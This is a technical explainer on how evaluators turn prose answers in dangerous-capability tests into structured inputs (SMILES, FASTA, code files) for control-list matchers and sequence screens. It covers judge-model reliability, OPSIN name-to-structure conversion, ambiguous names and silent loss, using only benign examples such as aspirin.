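# Extracting checkable claims from hazardous prose answers for automated tools

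## What does an automated checking tool need from a prose answer?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a language model can give someone real help with a chemical weapon, a biological agent or a cyberattack. A tester sends the model a set of requests and grades the answers. The answers are usually prose, with a compound's name in one sentence, a stretch of DNA in another and perhaps a block of code at the end. Expert grading is slow and expensive, so a second language model, called a judge, often scores each answer against a written rubric.

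Other software can test parts of the same answer directly. A control-list matcher compares a molecule with lists of regulated chemicals, a sequence search compares a DNA or protein string with a database, and a code analyser examines a program for flaws or malicious behaviour. These tools need structured input, such as a molecular structure, a string of letters, a registry number or a file, and do not accept paragraphs. An extractor is the program or model that produces this input from the prose. It looks for checkable claims, which are statements that a tool can test once they are in structured form.

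### Grading from prose alone

A published rubric shows some of what a judge can provide by itself. In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models and molecular models for procedures involving hazardous compounds and had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, grade the replies. One grade is a progress score from 0 to 10 for how far a reply advances the requested synthesis. A refusal scores 0, a reply with several key steps and major gaps scores 5, and only a complete, correct and usable procedure scores 10. GPT-4o's own replies averaged 4.57. Omni-Mol v2, a model built for chemistry, averaged 3.85 from text alone and 6.26 when it also received the molecule's graph.

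To give a score in the upper half of that scale, the judge has to decide from memory whether the chemistry is "correct". No software checks whether each compound exists or is the one the route needs. Wang and colleagues reviewed the judge's results by hand, which should catch some errors. A later reader would struggle to repeat that review, though, because the prompt limits the judge's reason to a sentence or two and forbids hazardous details in it. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the score comes without a list of the molecules the judge considered.

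*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, with those of three experts in chemical and biological safety. On fifty answers scored for how actionable their harmful content was, the judge put the answers in roughly the experts' order (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) but scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. On fifty longer dialogues, where a high score means that the tested model held firm, the judge scored 23.8 points above the experts, and the gap was widest on the dialogues that the experts rated least safe. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models and make no claim about absolute risk. They also found that this judge scored answers from OpenAI's GPT family 7.9 points above the average of five judges from other developers, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families, which is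 a concern for any design in which GPT-4o grades its own answers.

How well LLM judges do depends on the material. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for experiment planning, compared judge scores for predictive reasoning with those of two chemistry experts. On single reasoning traces, the judge scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 and 0.72, while the experts correlated with each other at 0.65. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm. Following an argument is close to what language models do well. The case for tools is strongest for a different sort of task, working out a property of a long string of letters.

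Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, ran protein sequences from language models through a chain of programs that estimate how natural a sequence looks, how confidently its fold can be predicted and whether it is likely to be toxic. The programs flagged 320 sequences in one model's answers. Five judges then decided whether each of the same answers was a genuine biosecurity threat. The best judge identified 56 of the 320, with 49 false alarms, and the other four found at most four each. Part of the gap arises because "genuine threat" is a stricter standard than a program's prediction. The judges were also scored against the programs' verdicts, which no laboratory had confirmed.

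Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, ran a less circular comparison, using labels that came from neither the judges nor the tool. They tested 100 safe stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless controls. A sequence classifier caught 63 of the stand-ins at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Three of the five judges caught between 1% and 5% of the stand-ins they scored, and a fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, gave a verdict on only 29 of them. The fifth, DeepSeek-v4-flash, caught 54 with 12 false alarms, while the classifier caught all 100 with the same number of false alarms. In an earlier run, DeepSeek caught none, so results on this task can vary widely between model versions.

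The judge is still needed, because a matcher that finds ethanol in an answer cannot tell whether the answer recommends ethanol or warns against it. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), human reviewers settled 51 disagreements between a judge and a rule-based grader over extracted chemical records, and sided with the judge in 43. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025), a system for Chemistry Olympiad problems, uses RDKit, an open chemistry toolkit, to verify molecular structures, and a judge to award partial credit where strict rules would give all or nothing.

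### What the tools accept

Aspirin has at least four written forms that matter here, besides the word "aspirin" itself.

| Format | Aspirin |
|---|---|
| Systematic name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C9H8O4/c1-6(10)13-8-5-3-2-4-7(8)9(11)12/h2-5H,1H3,(H,11,12)` |
| CAS number | 50-78-2 |

The systematic name describes the structure using fixed naming rules. SMILES represents the molecule as a string in which letters are atoms, brackets open a branch, `=` is a double bond, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. *ChEmREF* (2025), a benchmark for chemical emergency response, defines InChI as a unique textual representation of a substance. An InChI lists the formula first, then the connections between atoms, then the hydrogens. A CAS number is an identifier that points to a record in a registry and contains no structural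 information.

A checking tool typically accepts a chemical in only one or two forms. The control-list check in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the paper that introduced the chemistry agent ChemCrow, accepts a CAS number or a SMILES string. It looks for the molecule on lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. If it finds nothing, it computes the molecule's similarity to the listed ones and warns if that exceeds 0.35. The word "aspirin" would have to be converted to `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` or 50-78-2 before the check could start. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChemGuard-MS*, point out that one compound can reach a safety system as a name, a diagram, a database identifier or a SMILES string, and that exact matching covers only the compounds on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists classes of chemicals and not every relevant compound, according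 to *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*, so a matcher often has to test whether a molecule belongs to a class, and a structure is more useful for that too.

Sequence tools commonly read FASTA, a plain-text format with a header line that starts with `>` and the sequence beneath it. Here are two invented records, one of DNA and one of the short protein that it encodes:

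```
>tag_1
ATGGCTTGCAAAGGTTAA

>peptide_1
MACKG
```

*Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024) introduced one tool for this kind of material, the Common Mechanism, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distributes its test set for such screening as a FASTA file with a separate table of details about each sequence. The format is simple but strict, and JGI, the US Joint Genome Institute, warns users of its sequence programs that Microsoft Word files will cause errors.

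Computer security has its own registry, where CVE-2014-0160 identifies the record for Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A code analyser needs a file in a known programming language, such as `total.py` containing only the line `print(2 + 2)`.

### From the sentence to the tool

Extraction has six stages: locate the item, copy it exactly, convert it, validate it, bind it to the claim made about it, and pass it to the tool. The order matters because each stage uses only the previous stage's output.

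If the extractor misses an item, the grade will rest on whatever remains. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, describes this as a structural limit, because a later checker can keep, demote or rescue a passage but cannot insert one that extraction never selected. In *VeriFastScore* (2025), a system for checking facts in long answers, reviewers found missing claims in about 29% of the cases they examined, and in half of those the system had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports only 3 missing claims in a check of 410, but those 410 came from only 15 answers, so as many as one answer in five may have lost a claim. Both studies dealt with ordinary factual statements and provide little evidence about molecules or code.

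A small copying error can turn one molecule's string into a valid string for another. Ethanol in SMILES is `CCO`, and leaving out one `C` gives `CO`, which is methanol. The parser accepts it, the tool returns a correct verdict on the wrong molecule, and the output shows no sign of the mistake.

Conversion turns the copied text into the form that the tool accepts. For a chemical name, this means computing the atoms and bonds, a step known as name-to-structure conversion. If the converter returns nothing, the grader can see the failure and record the item as unresolved, meaning that it was noticed but not converted. A wrong structure is harder to detect, and it causes the grade to be based on the tool's result for a different compound.

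Validation can catch such errors if it checks more than whether the parser accepts the string, which is all that "valid" means. Quan and colleagues find a protein in an answer by taking the longest unbroken run of amino-acid letters and accepting it if it is 15 to 1,024 letters long. This rule suits their prompts, which ask for a protein sequence and nothing else. But A, C, G and T are also amino-acid letters, so the 18-letter DNA tag above would pass as a valid protein. Checking against an independent source is a stronger test. *A new semi-automated workflow for chemical data retrieval and quality checking* takes a record's CAS number, retrieves every synonym that the public database PubChem holds for it, and confirms the record only if the given name is among them. The remaining records go to a person. *MolQuest* (2026), a benchmark on working out chemical structures, cross-checks names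 and structures with PubChem and the conversion program OPSIN. Its list of language-model errors that needed human correction includes miscounted atoms in SMILES strings, which a few lines of code can count correctly. Validation can also be too strict and exclude a real item from the grade.

Binding links an item to the role, quantity and target the answer gives it. Binding errors make the grade wrong even when the tool's verdict is right, because a compound that the answer warned against counts as an ingredient, or 2 grams of one substance become 2 grams of another. Pronouns and vague references cause many of these errors. *MedScore* (2025), which evaluates medical answers, treats claims with such references as difficult or impossible to verify. According to the paper, repeated claims can also raise or lower a score because the system evaluates the same claim several times.

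The last stage is the hand-over to the tool. The tool may reject the input, time out or receive a file in the wrong language, and the grade then depends on how the surrounding program handles the error. Shao and colleagues send invalid inputs to review, whereas a fail-open rule counts missing or unreadable input as safe. Published tests of checking tools often start after all six stages. For example, Ali and colleagues explicitly exclude the step that turns a request into a structured plan, so their results apply to plans that are already in the right fields.

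### One answer, five records

Suppose a model gives this invented answer:

> Dissolve 2 g of 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid in 20 mL of ethanol and add a pinch of the usual stabiliser. Mark the tube with the 18-letter tag ATGGCTTGCAAAGGTTAA. Then add up the weights with this script:
>
> ```
> weights = [2.0, 1.5]
> total = sum(weights)
> print(total)
> ```

A careful extractor would produce five records.

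| Text in the answer | Tool input | Validation | Bound to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | parses; formula C9H8O4 | solute, 2 g | ready |
| ethanol | `CCO` | parses; formula C2H6O | solvent, 20 mL | ready |
| the usual stabiliser | none | no name to convert | additive, a pinch | unresolved |
| ATGGCTTGCAAAGGTTAA | FASTA record, type DNA | 18 letters, as stated | label on the tube | ready |
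| three lines of Python | `total.py` | parses | adds up the weights | ready |

The third row matters most. With it, the final report reads "four items clean, one unresolved", and a reviewer knows where to look. Without it, the report reads "four items clean", as it would for an answer that never mentioned a stabiliser. This is silent loss, where content in the answer never reaches the tool and the result shows no error.

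An extractor's performance can be measured by recall, the share of real items that it extracted, and precision, the share of extracted items that are right. If we count only usable inputs, the extractor in the table has a recall of 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and a precision of 4 out of 4, or 1.0. If it had also sent the DNA tag to a protein tool, it would have produced five inputs with four right, so precision would fall to 0.8 and recall would not change.

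### Misses and false alarms

The final grade also separates false alarms from misses. A false alarm is a reported hazard that the answer does not contain. A miss is a hazard in the answer that the report leaves out.

Low precision tends to produce false alarms. When Quan and colleagues ran their toxicity classifier alone on random strings matched to real toxins in length and letter frequencies, it flagged about 57% of them. An extractor that passes scrambled text to such a tool will therefore trigger it more than half the time, unless another check filters that text out first, as their two plausibility programs did.

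Low recall causes misses that a better tool cannot correct. The same classifier recognised 588 of 631 known toxins, or 93.2%. If it were used after an extractor with a recall of 0.8, and the two kinds of error were independent, it would catch about 0.8 × 0.932 = 75%. But recall alone is easy to inflate. One judge in the same study achieved perfect recall by labelling every plausible sequence plausible, but it recognised only 1.2% of the implausible ones.

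For this reason the two errors need separate rates. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports separate rates for automated reviewers of chemical synthesis plans, where the laboratory's records may support a plan, contradict it or leave a decisive fact unresolved. One rate covers unsupported plans that the reviewer approved, and the other covers supported plans that it held back. A committee of models approved 13 sound plans that a single model had held, while the single model referred to a human 18 unresolved plans that the committee had approved or rejected. A single accuracy figure would have hidden these opposite tendencies.

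Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the claim that the grade will support. Quan and colleagues chose their classifier for its high detection rate because they considered overlooking a real toxin far more consequential than flagging a harmless protein. If the claim is that a model is safe, misses are also worse because they leave no record to review, and each one makes the model look safer, which is what the developer wants to show. A false alarm leaves a sentence, a structure and a verdict that a chemist can review and overturn in a few minutes. If the claim were that a model is dangerous, false alarms would matter more.

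## How is a chemical name turned into a structure, and where does the conversion fail?

Most chemicals in a prose answer appear as names, but a control-list matcher needs a structure or a registry number. Software can look the name up in a database that stores names with their structures, or it can parse the name using the rules of chemical naming and build the structure from its parts.

The conversion method depends on the type of name. Lowe (2012), in *Extraction of chemical structures and reactions from the literature*, sorts chemical names into three classes, and caffeine has a name in each. "Caffeine" is a trivial name. No part of the word describes a part of the molecule, so only a dictionary can supply the structure. "1,3,7-trimethyl-1H-purine-2,6(3H,7H)-dione" is systematic, because its parts specify the atoms, bonds and positions. "1,3,7-trimethylxanthine" is semi-systematic, because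 it adds systematic prefixes to the trivial name xanthine.

A lookup service can convert trivial names, trade names and company research codes, but only if somebody has registered them. A parser can work out the structure of a molecule that nobody has ever made, as long as the name is systematic, but it cannot convert a brand name. Most published work uses the parser OPSIN, the Open Parser for Systematic IUPAC Nomenclature. IUPAC is the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which sets the naming rules. IUPAC's *OPSIN*, a guide on its site, suggests the program for compounds too uncommon to appear in general databases. The two methods overlap somewhat, because a parser needs a built-in vocabulary of roots such as "benzene", and OPSIN's vocabulary also includes some whole trivial names, such as "vitamin C".

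### When lookup services disagree

Looking a name up instead of computing a structure from it can also fail, because databases often attach different structures to the same name. Akhondi, Muresan and colleagues (2015), in *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases*, measured how often this happens. They downloaded eight databases in 2013, discarded every name that a parser could read, and checked whether each remaining name led to a single structure. Within a single database, 0.1% to 15.2% of these names led to more than one structure, depending on the database. Some of the ambiguous names referred to classes, such as "triglyceride", which pointed to about 14,000 compounds in the Human Metabolome Database.

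The problem was much larger between databases. Of the names that two databases shared, between 17.7% and 60.2% were ambiguous, with a median of 40.3%. Floxuridine, a cancer drug, had different structures in the widely used databases ChEBI and ChEMBL. The measure is strict, though, and counted the antibiotic ofloxacin as ambiguous because one database held two structures for it, even though one of them matched the other database's. Many of the differences concerned stereochemistry, the three-dimensional arrangement that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image. Ignoring stereochemistry lowered the ambiguity by a median of 13.7 percentage points.

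One remedy is to compare the structures that several services return for the same name. *How to crack a SMILES* (Müller, 2025) describes MoleculeResolver, a program that sends a name to as many as nine services. When Müller required more services to agree, precision rose and recall fell roughly in a straight line, because fewer names had enough matching answers. Agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of matching services suggests, because some services share data. PubChem, the US environmental agency's CompTox and CAS Common Chemistry exchange data, so an error in one can appear in all three.

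MoleculeResolver's tie-breaking rules can hide a disagreement between services. The program takes the structure that most services returned. If the candidates differ only in stereochemistry, it takes the more detailed one. Failing that, it takes OPSIN's structure, and then tests whether the names returned with each candidate parse to the same molecule. If none of this settles it, the program returns the candidate whose SMILES string comes first alphabetically, and issues a warning only if the user has switched warnings on. Alphabetical order makes the result repeatable, but it has nothing to do with which molecule the writer meant. A grader who uses a tool like this should turn the warning on and store every structure the services returned.

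### How OPSIN builds aspirin

Lowe rewrote most of OPSIN for his thesis and describes version 1.2.0, from December 2011, step by step. His steps apply as follows to aspirin's systematic name, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, which is not one of his examples. Exactly where the program splits the name depends on its vocabulary.

**Normalising.** OPSIN first replaces Greek letters, unusual primes and similar symbols with plain characters, and changes "sulph" to "sulf". Aspirin's name passes through unchanged.

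**Tokenising.** Chemical names mostly run their parts together without spaces, so OPSIN has to find the boundaries. It splits the name into tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces, and assigns each to one of 123 classes, such as position numbers, multipliers, groups and suffixes. A regular grammar specifies which classes can follow which. Software can run such a grammar as a finite-state automaton, a machine that is in one state at a time and moves to the next with each token it reads. At each point, OPSIN tries only the tokens that the current state allows.

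Lowe illustrates the benefit with propan-2-ol. A program that merely matched letters could cut it into "propa", "n-", "2-" and "ol", where "n-" is the prefix in n-butane. The grammar has no route through that sequence. The cut that survives is "prop", "an", "-", "2-", "ol": a chain of three carbons, single bonds only, with an alcohol group on the second. For aspirin the tokens would be:

```
2-  |  acet  |  yl  |  oxy  |  benz  |  oic acid
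```

OPSIN keeps every split of the whole name that its grammar allows, so some names have several readings. "Tetradecyl" could mean one chain of fourteen carbons ("tetradec") or four chains of ten ("tetra" and "dec"). A later rule chooses the single long chain unless the name includes four position numbers.

**Building the parse tree.** The program arranges the tokens in a tree that records which pieces belong together. In simplified form, aspirin's tree looks like this:

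```
word
├── substituent:  position 2, group "acet", suffix "yl"
├── substituent:  group "oxy"
└── root:         group "benz", suffix "oic acid"
```

The root is the parent molecule, and the substituents are the groups attached to it. A regular grammar cannot count nested brackets, so OPSIN pairs them after building the tree and rejects the name if any are unmatched. If a name has several words, OPSIN also applies a rule for how they relate. For example, "ethyl ethanoate" is a substituent followed by a complete word, and the rule for esters joins them through an oxygen atom.

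Each group in the vocabulary comes with a small structure, or fragment, which OPSIN loads as a list of atoms and bonds. Aspirin needs three fragments. Suffixes then modify the groups, and their effect depends on what they follow. For example, "yl" after "acet" gives acetyl, which keeps its double-bonded oxygen, while "yl" in "lauryl" gives a plain carbon chain.

| Piece of the name | Fragment | Atoms |
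|---|---|---|
| acetyl | CH3–C(=O)– | C2H3O |
| oxy | –O– | O |
| benzoic acid | a benzene ring with –COOH | C7H6O2 |

OPSIN first joins the fragments that combine without losing atoms, so acetyl and oxy become acetyloxy. It then makes the joins in which a group replaces a hydrogen. Here, acetyloxy replaces the hydrogen at position 2 of benzoic acid, next to the carbon that carries the acid group. The fragments add up to C9H9O4, and subtracting the replaced hydrogen gives C9H8O4, the correct formula for aspirin. The name has no brackets to show that "acetyloxy" is one unit or that the 2 refers to the ring, so OPSIN has to infer both.

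**Checking bonds.** OPSIN now places the double bonds in the ring, three of them for aspirin's six ring atoms. It then compares the number of bonds on each atom with the number that the element can form, and rejects a name that calls for, for example, a carbon with five bonds. This valence check catches impossible molecules but cannot detect when a possible molecule is the wrong one. For salts, OPSIN also balances the charges, so "magnesium chloride" receives two chlorides although the name mentions one.

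**Setting the stereochemistry.** Aspirin has no mirror-image forms, so this step does not apply to it. In (2S)-butan-2-ol, a simple alcohol, the second carbon is bonded to four different groups, and the "S" specifies which of their two possible arrangements the molecule has. OPSIN finds such atoms, ranks the attached groups by the Cahn–Ingold–Prelog rules, in which a higher atomic number ranks first, and uses the letter to set the arrangement. If it cannot rank the groups, it reports a failure.

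**Writing the result.** The output can be SMILES, InChI or CML, a markup format for chemistry. One molecule has many correct SMILES strings. Both of these are aspirin:

```
CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O
C(C)(=O)OC1=C(C(=O)O)C=CC=C1
```

A matcher that compared the raw strings would miss the match, so the same program must first convert both strings to canonical form, the single standard string it assigns to a molecule.

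### How often the structure is right

Testing a converter's accuracy requires names whose correct structures are known, and published names are a poor source. Lowe cites an earlier study that found 26% of the names in a sample of the literature formally unacceptable, compared with about 1% of names written by software. He therefore drew 30,000 random compounds from PubChem, had four commercial programs name them, and ran the names through OPSIN. A conversion counted as correct if the resulting InChI matched the original compound's. After exclusions, each of the four sets held between 29,301 and 29,961 names.

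OPSIN's recall ranged from 96.2% to 99.0% across the sets, and its precision from 97.9% to 99.3%. Lowe treats the precision figures as lower bounds because errors by the naming programs caused some of the mismatches. To estimate how many, he ran the names that OPSIN got wrong through two other converters, Marvin and ChemBioDraw. For names generated by ACD/Name, at least one of the two found the right structure in only 4.1% of these cases, which suggests that most of the names were wrong. For names generated by ChemBioDraw the figure was 45.5%, but there ChemBioDraw was converting names that its own software had generated.

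Converters can also produce matching structures because of a shared assumption. ACD/Name gave plain amino-acid names to compounds with no defined stereochemistry, and all three converters turned those names into the L form, the one common in nature. So "alanine" becomes L-alanine in the output, whether or not the writer meant to specify the stereochemistry.

The test on patents is closer to ordinary writing, but it measures only coverage, because nobody checked whether the structures were correct. Lowe collected 248,846 names from the headings of organic chemistry patent applications filed in the United States in 2011. He plotted how many of them each program could convert but gave no percentage recall, because he expected at least 10% of the "names" to be false finds or too incomplete to define a molecule. With the names as written, OPSIN's recall was 2 to 10% higher than its rivals'. Part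 of that lead came from typography, since ChemBioDraw failed on many Greek letters and primes. Once OPSIN's normalising step had cleaned the names, ChemBioDraw converted slightly more of them than OPSIN did.

*NISPO* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) reports a much larger test, which ran OPSIN 2.9.0 on the systematic names that PubChem lists for about 103 million molecules. For 99.0% of them, the canonical SMILES of the result matched the original molecule. The remaining 1% is about a million molecules, and the figure does not separate bad names from bad conversions. The set also favoured the parser, because it excluded salts and mixtures, molecules with more than 50 non-hydrogen atoms, and molecules containing any element outside a set of ten, and because a commercial program, Lexichem, had written every name.

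The same paper shows that OPSIN accepts some names that break IUPAC's rules. It mainly describes a new naming program, which an AI coding agent developed using OPSIN as the test of success. The program ended up producing such names, with informal abbreviations such as "boc" or without a final "e". This tolerance helps with untidy prose, but it means that a successful conversion does not prove that the name was well formed.

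These results justify using a parser for systematic names. Rule-based conversion is also far more accurate than a language model's own attempt. *SpecMol* (2025) reports 98% for OPSIN, a rule-based parser, and 45% for its specialised model. The results do not give the accuracy for names in a model's prose answer, which come from neither a naming program nor a patent attorney, so an evaluation team would have to measure that accuracy on its own sample.

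Finding the names in the text adds further errors. Lowe built a tool that locates names by testing which runs of words OPSIN can parse. It copes with missing and extra spaces better than a simple search does, but in his example it extracted "8-naphthyridine" from "1, 8- naphthyridine", losing the first position number. He also checked by hand 100 reactions that a complete system had extracted from patents. The system identified chemicals with 96.4% recall and 88.9% precision, so about one in nine of the chemicals it extracted was wrong, even with an excellent converter. It attached quantities to 98.8% of the reagents but only 64.9% of the products.

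### Names with more than one reading

Some names fit several molecules. Lowe's example is "aminomethylbenzene", which has no brackets or position numbers. If "aminomethyl" is one group, the nitrogen is attached to the carbon outside the ring. If "amino" and "methyl" are separate groups, both are attached to the ring, in one of three possible arrangements.

| Reading | SMILES |
|---|---|
| (aminomethyl)benzene | `NCc1ccccc1` |
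| 2-amino-1-methylbenzene | `Cc1ccccc1N` |
| 3-amino-1-methylbenzene | `Cc1cccc(N)c1` |
| 4-amino-1-methylbenzene | `Cc1ccc(N)cc1` |

OPSIN adds the missing brackets and returns the molecule in the top row. This is a sensible guess at what the writer meant, because someone who gives no position numbers probably has in mind a molecule that needs none, and only (aminomethyl)benzene qualifies. All four molecules have the formula C7H9N, so a formula check cannot show whether the guess is right.

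Small changes in typography can alter such a guess. The version of OPSIN that Lowe describes adds the brackets only when the two pieces run together without a hyphen. An extractor that leaves a line-break hyphen in the name, or removes a real one, can therefore change the structure OPSIN produces.

A space can also change the structure. "Tert-butyl acetate" is an ester and a common solvent, `CC(=O)OC(C)(C)C`. Without the space, the strict reading of "tert-butylacetate" is an acetate ion with a tert-butyl group on its carbon, `CC(C)(C)CC(=O)[O-]`. Patents often drop the space when they mean the ester, so Lowe wrote rules for guessing which is meant. The rules give the ester when, for instance, the attached group is a straight carbon chain, or when the strict reading would not specify where the group attaches. Tert-butylacetate meets none of the conditions he lists, so version 1.2.0 would presumably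 have returned the ion.

A current version of OPSIN may convert the same name to a different molecule than an older version did. According to OPSIN's *ReleaseNotes.txt* (2022), version 2.0.0 began reading more acetates written without a space as esters in 2015, and version 2.5.0 changed the rules for missing spaces again in 2020. A grade that depends on a converted name should therefore record the converter's version.

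Many pipelines remove the ion's negative charge, which might otherwise be a useful sign that something went wrong. MoleculeResolver neutralises charges where it can before it compares structures, which would turn the ion into 3,3-dimethylbutanoic acid. That acid has the same formula as the ester, C6H12O2.

In each of these cases the converter returns one valid string without indicating that it made a choice. The checking tool then gives a definite verdict on that string, and the grader sees a name, a structure and a result that all appear to fit. Since version 2.0.0, OPSIN has tried to detect ambiguous names. When it detects one, it still returns one structure but changes the status from SUCCESS to WARNING. This probably does not cover aminomethylbenzene, because once OPSIN has added brackets to the name, only one reading is left. The simplest command in OPSIN's Java library also returns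 only the SMILES string, so a program has to request the full result object to get the warning.

Wrappers can lose more information. ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents, includes one that passes names to OPSIN's web service. If the service returns any status except SUCCESS, the wrapper sets "parsed" to false and leaves the structure empty, so it would record a name that came back with a warning and a usable structure as a failure. The wrapper's outer status is still "success" because the request went through, so code that checks only that status would count a name with no structure as converted.

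The remedy is to store more than the structure. For aminomethylbenzene, a useful record would look like this:

```
text in answer:   aminomethylbenzene
structure used:   NCc1ccccc1
status, message:  as the converter returned them
converter:        OPSIN 2.9.0
other readings:   Cc1ccccc1N   Cc1cccc(N)c1   Cc1ccc(N)cc1
```

OPSIN does not list the other readings, and Lowe left that to future work. A chemist or a script can write out each reading in full, with brackets and numbers, and convert the four names separately. The checking tool should then run on all four structures. If the verdicts agree, the ambiguity does not affect the grade. If they differ, the item should be listed as "unresolved", with the readings attached for a person to judge. The answer may also show which reading is meant, for example by giving a CAS number or a boiling point. Running every reading will produce some false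 alarms, but these are easier to correct than a miss.

### Names that fail to convert

When Lowe added a new area of nomenclature to OPSIN, he aimed for each name to produce either the intended structure or none. If OPSIN produces no structure, the grader can still try a lookup. The project's list of OPSIN's gaps includes most alkaloids and terpenoids (two large families of natural products), the naming operations specific to natural products, and some rarer stereochemical terms. Inorganic chemistry was mostly missing in 2012, but later releases have added some of it.

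Gaps in nomenclature cause few of the failures in practice. Lowe examined a week of requests to the OPSIN website in December 2011 and found that the vast majority of failed requests contained unrecognised trivial names (such as drug names), spelling mistakes, names in other languages, or text that was not a name, such as formulas. A better grammar would not have helped with these. The next step for trivial names is to look them up in a dictionary, though dictionaries disagree. Neither method can resolve a reference like "the product".

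OPSIN can also report where a name breaks down. It reads the name from the left until it can't continue, then does the same from the right. The part that neither pass could read is the likely cause of the failure. In Lowe's invented "1,3-dimethyl-4-unknownyl-benzene", this isolates "unknown". Storing that fragment with the unresolved item lets a reviewer see whether the problem is a typing error or a word missing from OPSIN's vocabulary. The feature is off by default in the Java library.

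Failures are harder to handle when the parser returns a wrong structure that looks like a valid result. This can happen because some trivial names consist of pieces that a parser can read. For example, methanophenazine, a molecule found in methane-producing microbes, can be read as "methano" plus "phenazine", which gives the wrong molecule. Adding the name to the vocabulary fixes the error by overriding the grammar. The release notes record many such additions, but somebody has to notice each error first.

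Stereochemistry can also be lost. A "(+)" or "(−)" before a name gives the direction in which the substance rotates polarised light, and no algorithm can derive the arrangement of atoms from it. OPSIN ignores the sign, so the mirror images (+)-butan-2-ol and (−)-butan-2-ol both become butan-2-ol with no stereochemistry specified. Its documentation lists ignored stereochemistry as a reason for a WARNING. A separate option lets OPSIN skip other stereochemical terms it cannot interpret, which recovers structures it would otherwise fail to produce. This option is worth using if the grader keeps the warning and treats the arrangement as unknown.

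Typing errors can make a name unreadable to the parser or turn it into the name of a different substance. Most misspelt names do not parse, but a single letter separates ethane from ethene and "amino" from "imino", all of which are valid in names. Lowe built a trial spelling corrector that tried inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing one letter. To keep "imino" from turning into "amino", he allowed replacements only between neighbouring keys on a US keyboard. The results were promising, but he did not pursue the idea, chiefly because he doubted it would be accurate enough for unattended text mining. Müller's program generates variant spellings for lookup, but in some of his tests they improved the results only marginally. An extractor can reasonably suggest a corrected spelling if the record keeps the original text and marks the structure as coming from a correction. Replacing the name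 outright would hide that the original name matched no known substance.

### Converting sensitive names locally

The names in a dangerous-capability evaluation can be sensitive even when each is ordinary by itself, because a list of the chemicals in one answer may outline a procedure. Every online conversion sends part of that list to somebody else. For his study of failed requests, for example, Lowe read the names that users had submitted, and he counted 171 separate internet addresses in the week. He used the logs to find bugs, which is normal maintenance, but a laboratory with a confidential test set would not want its queries in those logs.

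OPSIN's website has moved from the University of Cambridge to EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, to secure the tool's long-term future. The site has more than 14,000 visitors a month, and the institute is linking OPSIN's output to databases such as PubChem, ChEBI and DrugBank through its UniChem service. This is convenient for public chemistry because a parsed structure leads straight to its database records. For sensitive names, the move changes only who receives the queries. ToolUniverse's wrapper, for example, now puts each name in the URL of a request to the institute, and servers routinely log URLs. By default, MoleculeResolver may send the same name to up to nine services.

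OPSIN is free under the MIT licence and runs from a single file on any computer with Java. It reads a text file with one name per line and writes the structures to another file, without a network connection. Since version 2.4.0 it can print each input name beside its result, which makes it harder to match a structure to the wrong name. A local copy also stays at the same version until the team changes it, so a rerun next year will treat tert-butylacetate the same way. Because it runs offline, a website outage cannot leave some of an answer's chemicals without structures.

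Trivial names need a local dictionary too. Several large databases, including PubChem, offer their records for download, and Akhondi and colleagues worked from downloaded copies. A team can build its own table of names and structures from two or three of these databases, keeping every structure that the sources give for a name. The table will go out of date and lack the newest trade names. Those names should stay unresolved until someone with clearance has looked at them, and should not be sent automatically to a web service.

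## How can a structure written by a language model be checked?

An answer may give a compound's structure as a SMILES string. If the answer only names the compound, an extractor that is itself a language model may write the string. In either case, the string can be malformed, or well formed but describe the wrong molecule. A parser such as RDKit's detects malformed strings, but detecting a wrong molecule requires comparing the string with a second source.

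### What a parser tests

RDKit first checks the syntax. It reads the string from left to right, adds an atom for each element symbol and normally bonds it to the previous atom. It returns to the atom where a branch began when it reaches the closing bracket, and it closes a ring when it reaches the second of two matching ring digits. Every bracket and ring digit therefore needs a partner. *Representation of Molecules by Sequences of Instructions* points out that a single mismatch makes the whole string invalid.

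If the syntax is valid, RDKit builds a graph of atoms and bonds and runs a valence check like OPSIN's. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example `C#C=C`, where `#` is a triple bond. The string has no brackets or digits to mismatch, but its middle carbon has five bonds, one too many.

The last check is for aromaticity. Lowercase letters stand for atoms in aromatic rings such as benzene, which chemists can draw with alternating single and double bonds. RDKit tries to place those double bonds and rejects the string if it can't. It also rejects any string with a lowercase atom outside a ring.

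Small changes to aspirin's string trigger each of these tests, except for the last change, which triggers none:

| String | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O)` | extra bracket | syntax error |
| `CC(=O)Oc1cccccC(=O)O` | second ring digit missing | syntax error: the ring never closes |
| `CC(=O)(O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | extra oxygen | valence error: a carbon with five bonds |
| `CC(=O)Oc1cccc1C(=O)O` | one ring carbon missing | aromaticity error: five carbons cannot pair up |
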